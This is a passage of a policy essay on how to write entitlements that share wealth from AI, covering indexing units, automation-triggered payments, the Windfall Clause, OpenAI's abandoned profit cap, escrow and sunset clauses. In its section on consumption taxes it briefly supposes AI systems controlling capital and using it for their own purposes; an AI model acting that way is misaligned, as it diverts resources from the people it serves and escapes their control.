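Money is the simplest unit, but it leaves people unprotected when prices rise. In the sixteenth century, some English colleges lived on fixed rents while prices rose. A 1576 law converted a third of each rent into grain. *Prices and Wages in England* reports that the law valued wheat at 6s. 8d. a quarter (eight bushels) and malt at 5s. A tenant who did not deliver grain had to pay its price in Winchester on the last market day before the rent was due.

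Under this law, a rent of £30 became £20 in money and 30 quarters of wheat. In the eighteenth century, the jurist William Blackstone estimated that the grain commonly brought in nearly twice as much as the money, or almost £40 in this example. A rent paid wholly in money would still have been £30, while one paid wholly in wheat would have been worth close to £120. The law's grain prices were already low in 1576, so some of this gain was immediate and did not come from later inflation.

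Neither a college nor its tenant could easily change the price of wheat in Winchester, but a king could reduce the value of money by putting less silver in the coins. In Scotland and France, where rulers did this much more than in England, some old money rents lost almost all their value. A corn rent was steadier over centuries than over a few years, because a bad harvest could double the price of grain within a year.

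Grain later became a poor unit too, because it lost value relative to wages. In 1576 an English labourer had to work for weeks to buy a quarter of wheat, while an American today can earn the price in a couple of hours. A college that still relied on corn rents could buy bread for its students but would struggle to pay its staff.

The United States repeated the colleges' mistake in 1996, when Congress replaced its main cash programme for poor families with a block grant, a fixed sum that states can spend fairly freely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* (2025), the basic grant has been $16.5 billion a year since then. Inflation cut its value by 49% between 1997 and 2024, and its share of GDP fell from about 0.19% to less than 0.06%. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families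 (TANF) at 26* found that the cash benefit bought less than in 1996 in all but six states.

Far fewer families now share the grant, 1.0 million in September 2023 compared with 5.1 million under the old programme in March 1994. This is partly because fewer of the people who qualify get help, an estimated 26% in 2018 compared with 79% in 1994. States also spend most of the money on other things, such as child care and job training.

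The TANF block grant lost half its value because Congress left the dollar amount unchanged, without ever voting to cut it. Congress has treated other block grants in much the same way, and nearly all those that the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities examined have lost value over time. Linking TANF to prices would have helped, but poorer states would still have received much less per child than the average, because the formula was based on old spending patterns.

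### Prices

A price index tracks the cost of a list of goods, weighted by how much households spend on each. Linking an entitlement to a price index protects people against general inflation and works well when the economy changes slowly.

New goods are hard to account for in a price index because they have no earlier price to compare with. Mobile phones went on sale in the United States in 1983, but the official index did not include them until 1998, after their price had fallen steeply. Missing that fall made measured inflation slightly too high, which helped anyone with an indexed payment. But new goods can also leave recipients worse off. In 1985 a family could look for work and do schoolwork without an internet connection. When a connection becomes a necessity, indexed payments don't rise to cover it, because nothing already in the index has become more expensive. The same would be true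 of a new drug that cost $50,000 and added ten healthy years to people's lives.

Scarce goods cause a different problem. Suppose AI halves the price of everything machines can make, while rents double because nobody can make more land in the cities where people want to live. The average household spends 35% of its budget on rent, so the index rises by only 2.5%. But a poor household that spends 60% on rent needs 40% more money to live as before, so its indexed payment now buys less than three-quarters of what it used to.

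A separate index for poor households would fix that example, but no index can protect a person's position relative to other buyers. If a good school has 100 places and sells them to the highest bidders, a family whose income has fallen from 20% of the average to 1.8% will not get one, however cheap food and clothes have become.

The government that pays an indexed entitlement may also control the office that calculates the index. Argentina's government manipulated its inflation figures from 2007 to 2015, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Citizens Are Not Fooled by Fake Statistics*, while it owed money on inflation-linked bonds. One investor called the resulting loss to bondholders Argentina's "other haircut", according to GlobalCapital's *Argentine voters elected a new president last week*. Official inflation for 2011 was 9.5%, while independent economists put it at 23%, GlobalCapital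 reported. A bond worth 100 pesos would have risen to 109.5 pesos instead of the 123 needed to keep up with prices, losing 11% of its real value in a year.

The government fined private economists who published higher estimates. Some of the arguments were about definitions. The Economist's *Argentina's inflation problem* (2012) describes one economist who counted the cost of domestic service and was told that it was "a wage, not a price". The head of the statistics office suggested that her predecessors had overstated inflation, perhaps to benefit bondholders. Her accusation may have been self-serving, but people who receive indexed payments do have a motive to exaggerate inflation, and those who make the payments have a motive to hide it.

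Poor Argentines had more to lose than investors did. MercoPress (2013) reports that official figures put urban poverty at 4.7%, while the Catholic University of Argentina calculated 27% using the true cost of living. A benefit limited to people below the official poverty line would have missed most of those who needed it.

### Wages

US Social Security calculates a new pension from a worker's past earnings, scaled up in line with average wages, so each generation's first pension keeps pace with pay. After that, the pension rises only with prices. Congress adopted this method in 1977 because the formula it had passed in 1972 accidentally compensated future retirees for inflation twice.

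Indexing pensions to prices suits slow growth. If wages outpace prices by 1% a year, a pension that starts at 40% of the average wage is still worth 31% of it after 25 years. At 10% a year, it would be worth less than 4%.

Linking payments to wages lets people share in growth only as long as workers do. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, wages would collapse while output soared, and a payment linked to wages would collapse too. Average pay can also rise because low-paid people lose their jobs. This happened in the United States in April 2020, when the pandemic had put millions of them out of work and average hourly pay jumped by almost 5% in a month. Employers can also affect a wage index by giving staff health insurance or other benefits that it leaves out.

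### National output

An entitlement paid as a share of GDP grows with the economy, no matter who earns the income. But GDP is an estimate, and Argentina's creditors have spent years in court over how to calculate it.

In 2005 Argentina's creditors accepted losses of about 75% on roughly $94 billion of debt. Some of them thought the government's growth forecasts were too low, so the government added a security to the deal that would pay out if the economy did better than forecast. Holders would share 5% of the excess in any year when both GDP and its growth beat the forecast, until total payments reached 48% of the security's face value.

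Statisticians measure real GDP using the prices and methods of a base year, which they are supposed to update every five to ten years. In 2014 Argentina moved its base year from 1993 to 2004. The change in methods alone made GDP about 27% larger. It also altered growth rates, with 2008 growth at 6.76% in the old series and 3.10% in the new one. Lord Justice Popplewell (2024), in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor*, wrote that "true" GDP does not exist as a real-world concept, because a country can legitimately measure it in many ways.

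Argentina adjusted the forecast once to fit the new series. That set the growth threshold for 2013 at 3.22%. Argentina reported growth of 2.93%, so it paid nothing. The investors said the contract required a fresh adjustment every year, which had the same effect as continuing to measure GDP by the 1993 method. English judges agreed and ordered Argentina to pay about €1.33 billion plus €233 million in interest, and to apply the same reading to later years, according to another Court of Appeal judgment in the case. In October 2024 the UK Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal (City AM's *UK Supreme Court rejects hearing of Argentina's £1bn bond case*). Maza (2026) reported in *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* that the government still faced new claims in June 2026.

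Understating inflation made this dispute more awkward for Argentina. It saved the country money on inflation-linked bonds, but it also overstated real GDP, which, as MercoPress noted, risked triggering a payment of billions on the GDP-linked securities.

Under the investors' reading, payments until 2035 depend on a measure of the economy based on 1993. The expert witnesses agreed that no statistics office had ever kept an old series going in this way, and Argentina objected that it might have to pay during a recession. The investors preferred an outdated measure to one the government could shift by choosing when to update it. They could also enforce their contract in London, whereas citizens with a claim on their own government would have to rely on its courts.

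GDP can also change when little has changed for the people living in a country. Ireland's grew by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there on paper. An Irish law promising people a share of GDP would have required much larger payments without a matching rise in what the government could tax. If AI companies moved their software out of a country, GDP and the payment could fall just as suddenly.

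### Why a claim on one tax may run dry

A government could promise a share of the revenue from a particular tax instead of a share of output. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that AI could undermine the main taxes one after another, so this promise may be less safe than it looks, even though the money already exists.

Taxes on labour would go first. Let α be the share of output that goes to capital, and ε the percentage by which people cut their work when their take-home pay falls by 1%. The most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

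(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% when capital earns 40% of output, 9.5% when capital earns 90%, and about 1% when capital earns 99%. Raising the tax rate cannot help once there are hardly any wages to tax.

Korinek and Lockwood would then rely on consumption taxes. A constant 25% tax on spending has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages and the wealth people already hold, because people pay it when they spend either one. Unlike a yearly tax on investment returns, it does not penalise saving. In their model of an economy without labour, a government could in principle use this tax to make everyone's consumption almost equal without slowing growth. In practice, people would evade a very high tax or make more things at home instead of buying them. Replacing all current US taxes would already take a rate of about 37.5%.

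Consumption taxes would also fail if most output never reached human consumers. This could happen if a few owners had more than they wanted to spend and reinvested the rest, or if AI systems controlled the capital and used it for their own purposes. The government would then have to tax that capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting from a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow.

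In the simplest version, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. Capital that would otherwise grow by 20% a year would then grow by about 15%. If people care more about evening out their consumption over time, the best rate is about 11%, and capital would grow by about 7% a year. People would receive more under the higher rate for almost 14 years, and more under the lower rate after that.

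An example with invented numbers shows what this sequence would do to three claims, each worth 10% of something different.

| Period | Output | Wages | Household spending | 10% of wages | 10% of spending | 10% of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 55 | 70 | 5.5 | 7 | 10 |
| Wages fade | 500 | 25 | 350 | 2.5 | 35 | 50 |
| AI reinvests most output | 5,000 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 50 | 500 |

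The claim on wages disappears, which people would notice. The decline in the claim on spending is harder to notice, because the payment rises in each period even as it falls from 7% of output to 1%. A law can avoid both problems by defining the payment as a share of output and letting later governments choose which taxes fund it.

A share of profits or other capital income would capture money that shifted from wages to capital, but owners can understate their profits. Korinek and Lockwood see equity stakes as a kind of insurance, because returns would stay modest if AI stalled and probably rise if it transformed the economy. Huang and Manning's objection to late redistribution applies to any government that waits until the last stage to tax AI capital. The model simply assumes the owners or the AI systems would pay.

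### Universal basic compute

In 2024 Sam Altman wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future model, GPT-7, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research, TechSpot reported. By April 2026 he was less convinced that fixed cash payments would be enough, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He favoured collective ownership, which could be "in compute or in equities or something else".

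A compute allowance would protect people from losing access to AI if its price rose. Its value to someone who needs to pay rent is much harder to predict, because it depends on how fast people build computers. If an allowance sells for $200 a month and the price of computing halves every year, it will sell for about 20 cents a month after ten years. It can still do all the work it did before, and with better software it may do much more, but selling it would contribute almost nothing toward rent. If chips stay scarce while software improves, the same allowance could become worth far more than anyone meant to promise.

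An equal share of all the computing power in a country would be less risky. If the price of computing halved each year while the amount doubled, each person's share would still sell for $200. This version resembles universal basic capital, and Growiec and colleagues find that income may end up going to hardware, which is a reason to take it seriously. A share of one particular model would be a poor substitute, since few people would want to buy time on GPT-7 once GPT-9 was available.

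Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, doubt that anyone knows how to apportion compute in practice, and prefer to give people financial assets. A provider could also shrink a compute allowance in many ways, such as by slowing the service, restricting resale or changing how it counts tokens (the chunks of text that models process, which have no standard length). Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, objects more broadly that private schemes of this kind could replace citizenship with dependence on a company.

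### Energy, land and services

A kilowatt-hour will be the same amount of energy in 2060 as it is now, and machines will still need electricity. An entitlement to a fixed number of kilowatt-hours would protect people if data centres bid up the price of power. However, the entitlement would lose most of its value if power became very cheap. Its value would also depend on the hour of delivery, since wholesale prices sometimes drop below zero on sunny afternoons and can be very high on still winter evenings. A supplier who chose when to deliver, or how much to charge for using the grid, could make the entitlement worth much less.

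A claim on land rents does best in the situation where a price index does worst. If machines make everything else cheap, landowners may collect much of the gain, and people with such a claim would share it. Korinek and Lockwood add that taxing unimproved land does not reduce the amount of land. They would treat radio frequencies and orbital slots for satellites similarly, but warn that the supply of some resources only looks fixed. A high tax on rare-earth deposits could discourage people from searching for more. A claim on land would lose value if people no longer needed to live near cities. Officials could also manipulate the claim's value, because someone has to estimate what land is worth without its buildings, and a planning decision can multiply that worth overnight.

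A promise of a named service, such as medical care or schooling, protects people from a rise in the service's price. It can still fail through long queues or poor quality, both of which the provider controls. The wording of the promise can also decide what it covers decades later. Since 1965 the US Medicare programme for older people has covered care that is "reasonable and necessary", so it now pays for scans and operations that did not exist then. But the original law left out most drugs that patients take at home, and Congress took about forty years to add them.

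### Combining units and changing them later

Each unit fails in different circumstances, so a law could use more than one. The corn rents were a simple combination of one third grain and two thirds money. The next table starts with a payment of 20 when average income is 100, and compares 25 years of 10% growth with a slump that halves incomes.

| Unit | Share of average income after the boom | What it buys in the slump |
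|---|---|---|
| Prices | 1.8% | 20 |
| Average income | 20% | 10 |
| Half of each | 10.9% | 15 |
| Whichever is higher | 20% | 20 |

The basket limits the damage in both cases and never costs the payers as much as "whichever is higher". That last option protects people fully but, like the combination of a floor and a share, is hardest to afford in a slump.

An entitlement that rises each year by the larger of price growth and income growth can cost more than intended. Suppose prices rise by 10% in the first year while incomes stay flat, and incomes rise by 10% in the second while prices stay flat. Both have risen by 10% over the two years, but the payment has risen by 21%. Britain's "triple lock" has this flaw because it raises the state pension each year by the highest of price growth, earnings growth and 2.5%. In 2021 the government suspended the earnings part for a year, because pay was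 rebounding from the pandemic and would have pushed pensions up by more than 8%. A better rule would calculate what the payment would be if it had followed each index from the start, and pay the larger amount.

Even a good combination will not cover goods and kinds of income that nobody has thought of. A law could therefore let an independent body redefine the unit to serve a stated purpose, such as keeping the payment high enough for an adult to take part in ordinary life. The body would then include the cost of a phone once ordinary life required one. GlobalCapital argued that only a respected, independent committee drawing up a new basket could restore confidence in Argentina's inflation figures.

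An independent statistics office can still make changes that recipients dislike. The UK Statistics Authority considers Britain's Retail Prices Index a poor measure of inflation, and from 2030 it will calculate the index using the methods of a better one that usually rises more slowly. Pension funds that own bonds linked to the Retail Prices Index stood to lose a lot of money, so they challenged the change in court. They lost in 2022, and the government has refused to compensate bondholders. The statisticians were probably right about the index, but a person living on a payment linked to it would still end up with less.

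By Grossman and Hart's reasoning, a body that can redefine the unit holds the residual rights over the entitlement, so it matters who appoints its members. If the owners of AI could appoint them, a vague purpose would be easier to abuse than a formula, because a committee's view of ordinary life is harder to check than whether a payment equals 20% of GDP divided by the population.

One compromise is to write a formula into the law and let the body replace it only with one that pays at least as much at the time of the change. The body could also have to publish the old measure alongside the new one for some years, so people could see what the change had cost them. If its members did nothing, or a government left its seats empty, the payment would continue to rise under the old formula. By contrast, the TANF grant stays at a fixed dollar amount unless Congress votes to change it, so inflation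 could halve its value without a vote.

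## Commitments that take effect when automation reaches a set level

Lawmakers can write an entitlement that both starts and rises without a new vote. It starts when a trigger occurs, which is a measurable event fixed in advance. For example, a law could promise every adult $1,000 a month once unemployment passes 15%. If unemployment never gets that high, the promise costs nothing, so people who doubt that AI will replace many workers have little reason to oppose it.

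### Why the promise looks cheap

Suppose a promise would cost a company $100 billion if AI replaced most workers, and nothing otherwise. A director who thinks there is a 1% chance of that expects the promise to cost $1 billion on average. A union leader who thinks the chance is 50% expects it to be worth $50 billion. They can sign without settling who is right, and the deal gets easier the lower the director's estimate is and the higher the union leader's is. But the people who run AI companies often expect AI to replace a lot of work, so the promise may look expensive to them.

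A trigger also saves time, because lawmakers agree on the terms in advance and people don't have to wait for a new law during the crisis. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act.

To work, a commitment that takes effect at a set level of automation needs a metric, such as the unemployment rate, and a threshold. It must also specify the payment, name someone to decide whether the metric has crossed the threshold, and give someone the power to enforce that decision. Nobody has to forecast whether mass automation will happen, but whoever chooses the metric has to predict how it would show up in the statistics.

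### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies sign contracts to donate part of any extremely large profits. The companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The donation rate would depend on a company's yearly profit as a percentage of world output. In the paper's example, the rate rises in brackets, as in an income tax. The dollar amounts below assume world output of $120 trillion a year.

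| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | In dollars | Share the company donates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | The first $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $3 trillion would donate $10.8 billion from the second bracket and $360 billion from the third. That totals about $371 billion, which is 12% of its profit, or around $45 for each person in the world. Because each rate applies only within its bracket, the company would never donate more than 50 cents of an extra dollar of profit. Under the Sanders bill, by contrast, a small increase in sales could cost a company half its equity.

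Hardly any company has earned enough to owe anything. Saudi Aramco would have owed around $600 million for 2022, when it made about $161 billion and the threshold, 0.1% of world output, was roughly $100 billion.

The thresholds rise with world output, so if AI multiplied output by ten, a company could earn $1.2 trillion a year and donate nothing. Companies also owe much less in total when several of them share the profits. At current output, one company earning 4% of world output would owe about $731 billion, but four companies earning 1% each would owe only $43 billion in total. Owners could therefore owe less by splitting their company, unless the contract combined the parts' profits.

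No leading AI company has publicly signed a Windfall Clause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) modelled companies racing to build transformative AI and found that they would often benefit from signing, especially when the race was dangerous. The forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit managers, who would gain influence over huge donations that would otherwise go to shareholders, and that this could make them more eager to win the race.

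In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova (a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which works on ways to share wealth from AI) thinks the original version is probably no longer enough. Companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits, and so put off reaching the threshold indefinitely. Yelizarova considers equity stakes harder to evade, though the public would have to obtain them early and guess which companies will profit.

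### What the 2026 proposals specify

In a 13-page set of policy ideas published in April 2026, OpenAI proposed that income support, wage insurance and cash payments expand automatically once measures of AI job displacement pass set limits (Cabili, 2026, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund*). The extra help would wind down as the labour market recovered.

OpenAI doesn't say what those limits are or how much anyone would receive, but it does suggest a 32-hour working week for its proposed trials. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". The company's public policy agenda from June (OpenAI, 2026) mentions adaptive safety nets only briefly, in a list of more ambitious ideas.

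Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework, also from June 2026, gives more detail. It uses unemployment as the main trigger because the rate is widely understood and regularly measured.

| US unemployment | Main proposals | What the framework leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants | How much money goes into each account |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, monthly payments to people who have exhausted it, rules on the pace of job losses | The size of the payments, and how long unemployment must stay this high |
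| Above "historical peaks" | Long-term income replacement, perhaps including a UBI or a sovereign wealth fund | The threshold, the payments and the taxes that would fund them |

Unemployment was 4.3% when the framework came out, Fortune (2026) reported. The "historical peaks" could mean 14.8%, the US rate in April 2020 and the highest monthly rate since 1948, or the roughly 25% that economists estimate for 1933. Gizmodo presumes the last tier starts above the 1933 level. In today's labour force, the difference between the two rates is about 17 million unemployed people.

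Anthropic says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for the last tier. It also doesn't rely on a trigger for its capital accounts, because they need years to grow and must start "before disruption is visible". The framework makes recommendations to the government and doesn't commit Anthropic to paying for them, although the company says it is willing to help. Alongside the framework, it has pledged $350 million for research and a fellowship programme, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

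A badly chosen threshold may be hard to change, which is a good reason to leave numbers out at first. But a government then still has to negotiate the threshold and the payment, possibly after most people have lost their leverage. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that AI companies should focus on building measurements and "self-activating triggers" for now, because social contracts they draw up in advance would lack credibility and a coalition to enforce them.

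### Whether AI could pay for a basic income

A law could also start payments once AI was productive enough to fund them. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, tries to calculate that point for a UBI of $1,000 a month for every American adult, which would cost about 11% of GDP. The model holds the share of tasks that machines perform at 42% and assumes that no new kinds of work appear. The government collects 14.5% of the income from AI, after operating costs of perhaps 60%.

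Nayebi finds that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation. It would reach that level around 2028 if its capability doubles every year, around 2031 if it doubles every two years, and around 2052 if it doubles every ten. Raising the public share to a third lowers the required productivity to about three times. Weaker competition between AI companies also lowers it, because it increases their profits.

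The main result has a serious problem. If costs take 60% of AI's income and the government gets 14.5% of the rest, the government receives 5.8% of that income. For that to equal 11% of GDP, AI would have to earn 190% of GDP, which is impossible at any level of capability. A public share of one third is more plausible, because with operating costs of 50%, AI would have to earn 66% of GDP.

The tax rate therefore matters as much as the technology. A law that started a UBI when AI became capable enough, but left taxes unchanged, would commit the government to payments that this source could not fund. The law would also need a new statistic, because no official agency measures how productive AI is compared with earlier automation.

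### How unemployment triggers have performed

The United States has had an automatic trigger for extending unemployment benefits since 1970. Regular benefits last up to 26 weeks in most states, and the Extended Benefits programme adds up to 13 weeks, or 20 in some states when unemployment is very high. The standard test uses the insured unemployment rate, the share of covered workers drawing regular benefits. To trigger the extension, this rate must average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years.

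The insured rate leaves out people who have used up their regular benefits, so it can fall when people run out of benefits without finding work. States may add a test based on the ordinary unemployment rate. The test is met when that rate averages at least 6.5% over three months and is at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years.

Congress weakened the programme in August 1981, a month after a recession began. It abolished a national trigger and raised the thresholds for individual states. Unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982, and Congress had to create a temporary relief programme. In the recession of 1990 and 1991, only about ten states qualified for extended benefits, so Congress intervened again.

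Extended benefits can also stop too soon. California lost them in May 2012 because its unemployment rate, though about 11%, was no longer rising. This happened even though Congress had let states compare the rate with a third earlier year. More than 90,000 people lost their payments. If AI pushed unemployment to 20% and it stayed there, both tests described above would eventually end the benefits.

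Florida sets the maximum length of its regular unemployment benefits once a year, using the average unemployment rate from July to September. In spring 2020 unemployment in the state rose to about 14%, but the limit stayed at 12 weeks because it was based on the low rate of the previous summer. The limit rose to 19 weeks in January 2021, after unemployment had fallen to about 5%. Emergency federal programmes covered much of the gap.

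The record includes some success, since extended benefits were available in nearly every state by the middle of 2020. But Congress repeatedly had to rescue a system that was supposed to work without it, and a legislature in an automated economy might have less reason to step in.

### Metrics that miss the harm

Unemployment statistics count jobless people only if they are looking for work. Suppose 17 million people in a labour force of 170 million are unemployed, a rate of 10%. If five million of them give up looking, the rate falls to 7.3% even though nobody has found a job, and Anthropic's second tier could end as a result.

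Automation may not raise unemployment at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall until everyone can find work, so a trigger based on unemployment would never take effect, however poor people became. Anthropic recommends watching wages and the labour share as well, but gives no thresholds for them. A law could start payments when any one of several measures crossed its limit, which would miss fewer disasters but cause more false alarms.

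If a metric counts only jobs lost to AI, someone has to decide what caused each loss. An employer could blame weak sales, or avoid announcing layoffs by not replacing workers who leave. The United States had a similar problem with Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. For years the Labor Department turned away many software workers because it said code was not an "article" like a shirt or a car. It changed this policy in 2006, after workers challenged it in court.

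Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns against repeating those narrow rules and calls for helping all unemployed workers. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* agrees, because nobody knows which workers AI will affect.

This is good advice for unemployment insurance, but it makes a large promise more expensive because ordinary recessions could trigger it. US unemployment has reached 10% in three downturns since 1980, none of them related to AI. A law could require both high unemployment and record output, which would exclude most recessions without anyone having to prove what caused the job losses. It would still miss a collapse in wages if employment stayed high.

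### OpenAI's profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a company that could take money from investors. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Any profit beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose mission is to benefit humanity. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and could enforce the rule.

OpenAI began to loosen the cap before anyone came close to reaching it. According to press reports in 2023, it had agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it in about four years. In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the cap and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years.

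Suppose the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion. The table leaves out the nonprofit's right to extra shares.

| Total paid to all owners over time | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the stake is better for the nonprofit until the total reaches about $1.35 trillion. Above that, the cap is better, and the difference soon becomes very large. The nonprofit gave up much of its claim on the kind of success the cap was meant for in exchange for a more certain claim on ordinary success.

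Sam Altman argued in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. OpenAI also needed money, and SoftBank could have cut a planned funding round from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Without that money, there might never have been any profit above the cap. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, won some concessions on safety and control and let the restructuring go ahead.

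The sequence suggests a general weakness in conditional promises. As the chance of having to pay $100 billion rises from 1% to 50%, the expected cost rises from $1 billion to $50 billion, even though no payment is due yet. The promiser's incentive to back out therefore grows before the promise takes effect, when the public may not yet be paying attention.

Anthropic has also withdrawn a conditional commitment. In 2023 it promised to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outran its safety measures, but in February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Although this promise concerned training rather than payments, the company could likewise rewrite it. Its June framework makes a similar argument about slowing job losses, that a company that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to others. This is a reason to put such commitments into a law that binds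 every company.

### Making a trigger harder to escape

It helps to have an outsider judge whether a threshold has been reached when one side would profit from a false answer. Under an earlier contract, Microsoft stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it early. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. Microsoft could insist on this because OpenAI needed its cooperation, but ordinary people would need someone to insist on their behalf.

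A company can fall far short of a precise promise. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, writes that OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of its computing power but gave it only 1% to 2%.

However, having a reliable judge of whether conditions are met does not help if the conditions are badly chosen. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds to release money for poor countries during a pandemic, and an outside firm checked whether outbreaks met the conditions. After 2018, Ebola killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but the bonds paid nothing because fewer than 20 people had died in any second country. The bonds released about $196 million for Covid-19 in April 2020, after the virus had killed around 150,000 people worldwide.

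A lower threshold makes it more likely that payments start while people still have leverage, but it may start them only slightly earlier. If the number of workers displaced by AI doubles every year, lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% starts payments just one year earlier, and delays in the statistics could take up most of that year.

Low thresholds also cause false alarms. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The United States met that condition in July 2024, but no recession followed. The payment would have cost about $200 billion at the size Sahm suggested, 0.7% of GDP.

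A false alarm costs less if payments increase gradually as automation advances. A law could, for example, pay out 1% of GDP for each percentage point by which the labour share falls below 50%. At today's output, each American adult would receive roughly $1,150 a year for the first point, and about $11,500 if the labour share fell to 40%. The early payments would also test the system and give millions of people a reason to defend it, and no single threshold would matter enough to cause a large fight.

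Escrow deals more directly with a company that changes its mind. The company hands shares to an independent trustee, who gives them to the public if the trigger fires by a set date and otherwise returns them. The company can still dispute whether the event happened, but the transfer no longer depends on its willingness. The shares would tend to be most valuable if the company profited from automation, but they might be worthless if a competitor replaced it.

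The trustee and the company must not be able to cancel the arrangement by agreement. OpenAI's nonprofit board, for example, accepted the restructuring that removed the profit cap. An escrow contract could require both a court and a body elected by the beneficiaries to approve any change. Even then, a government could seize the shares, as Hungary did with private pensions. Escrow still looks like the strongest of these remedies, because the company hands over the shares while it thinks it may get them back.

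## Expiry dates and scheduled renegotiation

Lawmakers can include a sunset clause, which makes a rule expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. People who don't yet know what the AI economy will look like could then sign a deal now and replace it once they know more. But the clause could also force them to bargain again after they have lost their leverage.

### Intelsat's two agreements

MacAskill wants any major new institution for governing superintelligence to be explicitly temporary, so that it ends unless its members reauthorise it. Its designers will know little about the world it has to operate in, and it may be too powerful to leave in place by default.

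A limited term can also make an agreement easier to reach. When coffee-exporting countries were negotiating export quotas in 1962, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with growing harvests wanted room to expand. They settled on a fixed-term agreement. Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models such treaties and finds that states are more likely to limit an agreement's duration, and plan to renegotiate, when they are less sure who will gain from it.

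MacAskill's main example is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. He and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the early 1960s the United States had such a large technical lead that European governments could not credibly threaten to build a rival system. The interim agreements of 1964 gave the US 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would not fall below 50.5%. An American company, COMSAT, managed the network. The most important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the US still had to win over some allies.

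In return, the US promised to negotiate definitive terms later. Everyone expected its lead to shrink, so the Europeans could look forward to a better deal, and the Americans tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

Negotiators took only two years to agree on the interim terms. The first satellite flew in 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Talks on the definitive terms began that year, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, ended COMSAT's management after a transition and made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

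Europe gained at the second stage, but the US had already used its early control to secure what it wanted most, the choice of geostationary satellites. These stay above one point on the equator and need cheaper ground stations, which suited the US plan to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did.

In a deal over AI wealth, the owners of AI would be in Europe's position, because they expect to grow stronger, and ordinary people would be in the position of the Americans. If the owners offered generous payments for ten years and a promise to renegotiate afterwards, people should be wary. They would do better to use their early leverage, as the Americans did, to get benefits that will last after that leverage is gone.

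MacAskill's later Forethought proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, draws heavily on Intelsat and avoids locking in major decisions where possible. However, it concerns an institution that would hold power over people. If nobody acted, a sunset clause would end that institution's power, whereas a sunset clause on an entitlement would end people's income.

### Bargaining again from a weaker position

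In the earlier example, owners and workers produced 100 together, and Nash's bargaining formula gave the workers 45. Suppose they sign a ten-year deal for that amount. When it expires, joint output has risen to 300, but the owners could produce 280 alone. The workers' fallback has fallen from 10 to 4, because data centres have bid up the price of land and energy. Cooperation now adds only 16, so the same formula gives the workers 4 plus half of 16, or 12.

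Most of the workers' loss comes from the owners' improved fallback. Even if the workers' own fallback had stayed at 10, they would get only 15. But the first deal can also specify what happens if the new talks fail, and this greatly changes the result.

| If talks fail | Workers' fallback | Owners' fallback | Workers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deal lapses | 4 | 280 | 12 |
| The deal lapses, but owners must pay 60 | 64 | 220 | 72 |
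| The old payment of 45 continues | 45 | 255 | 45 |
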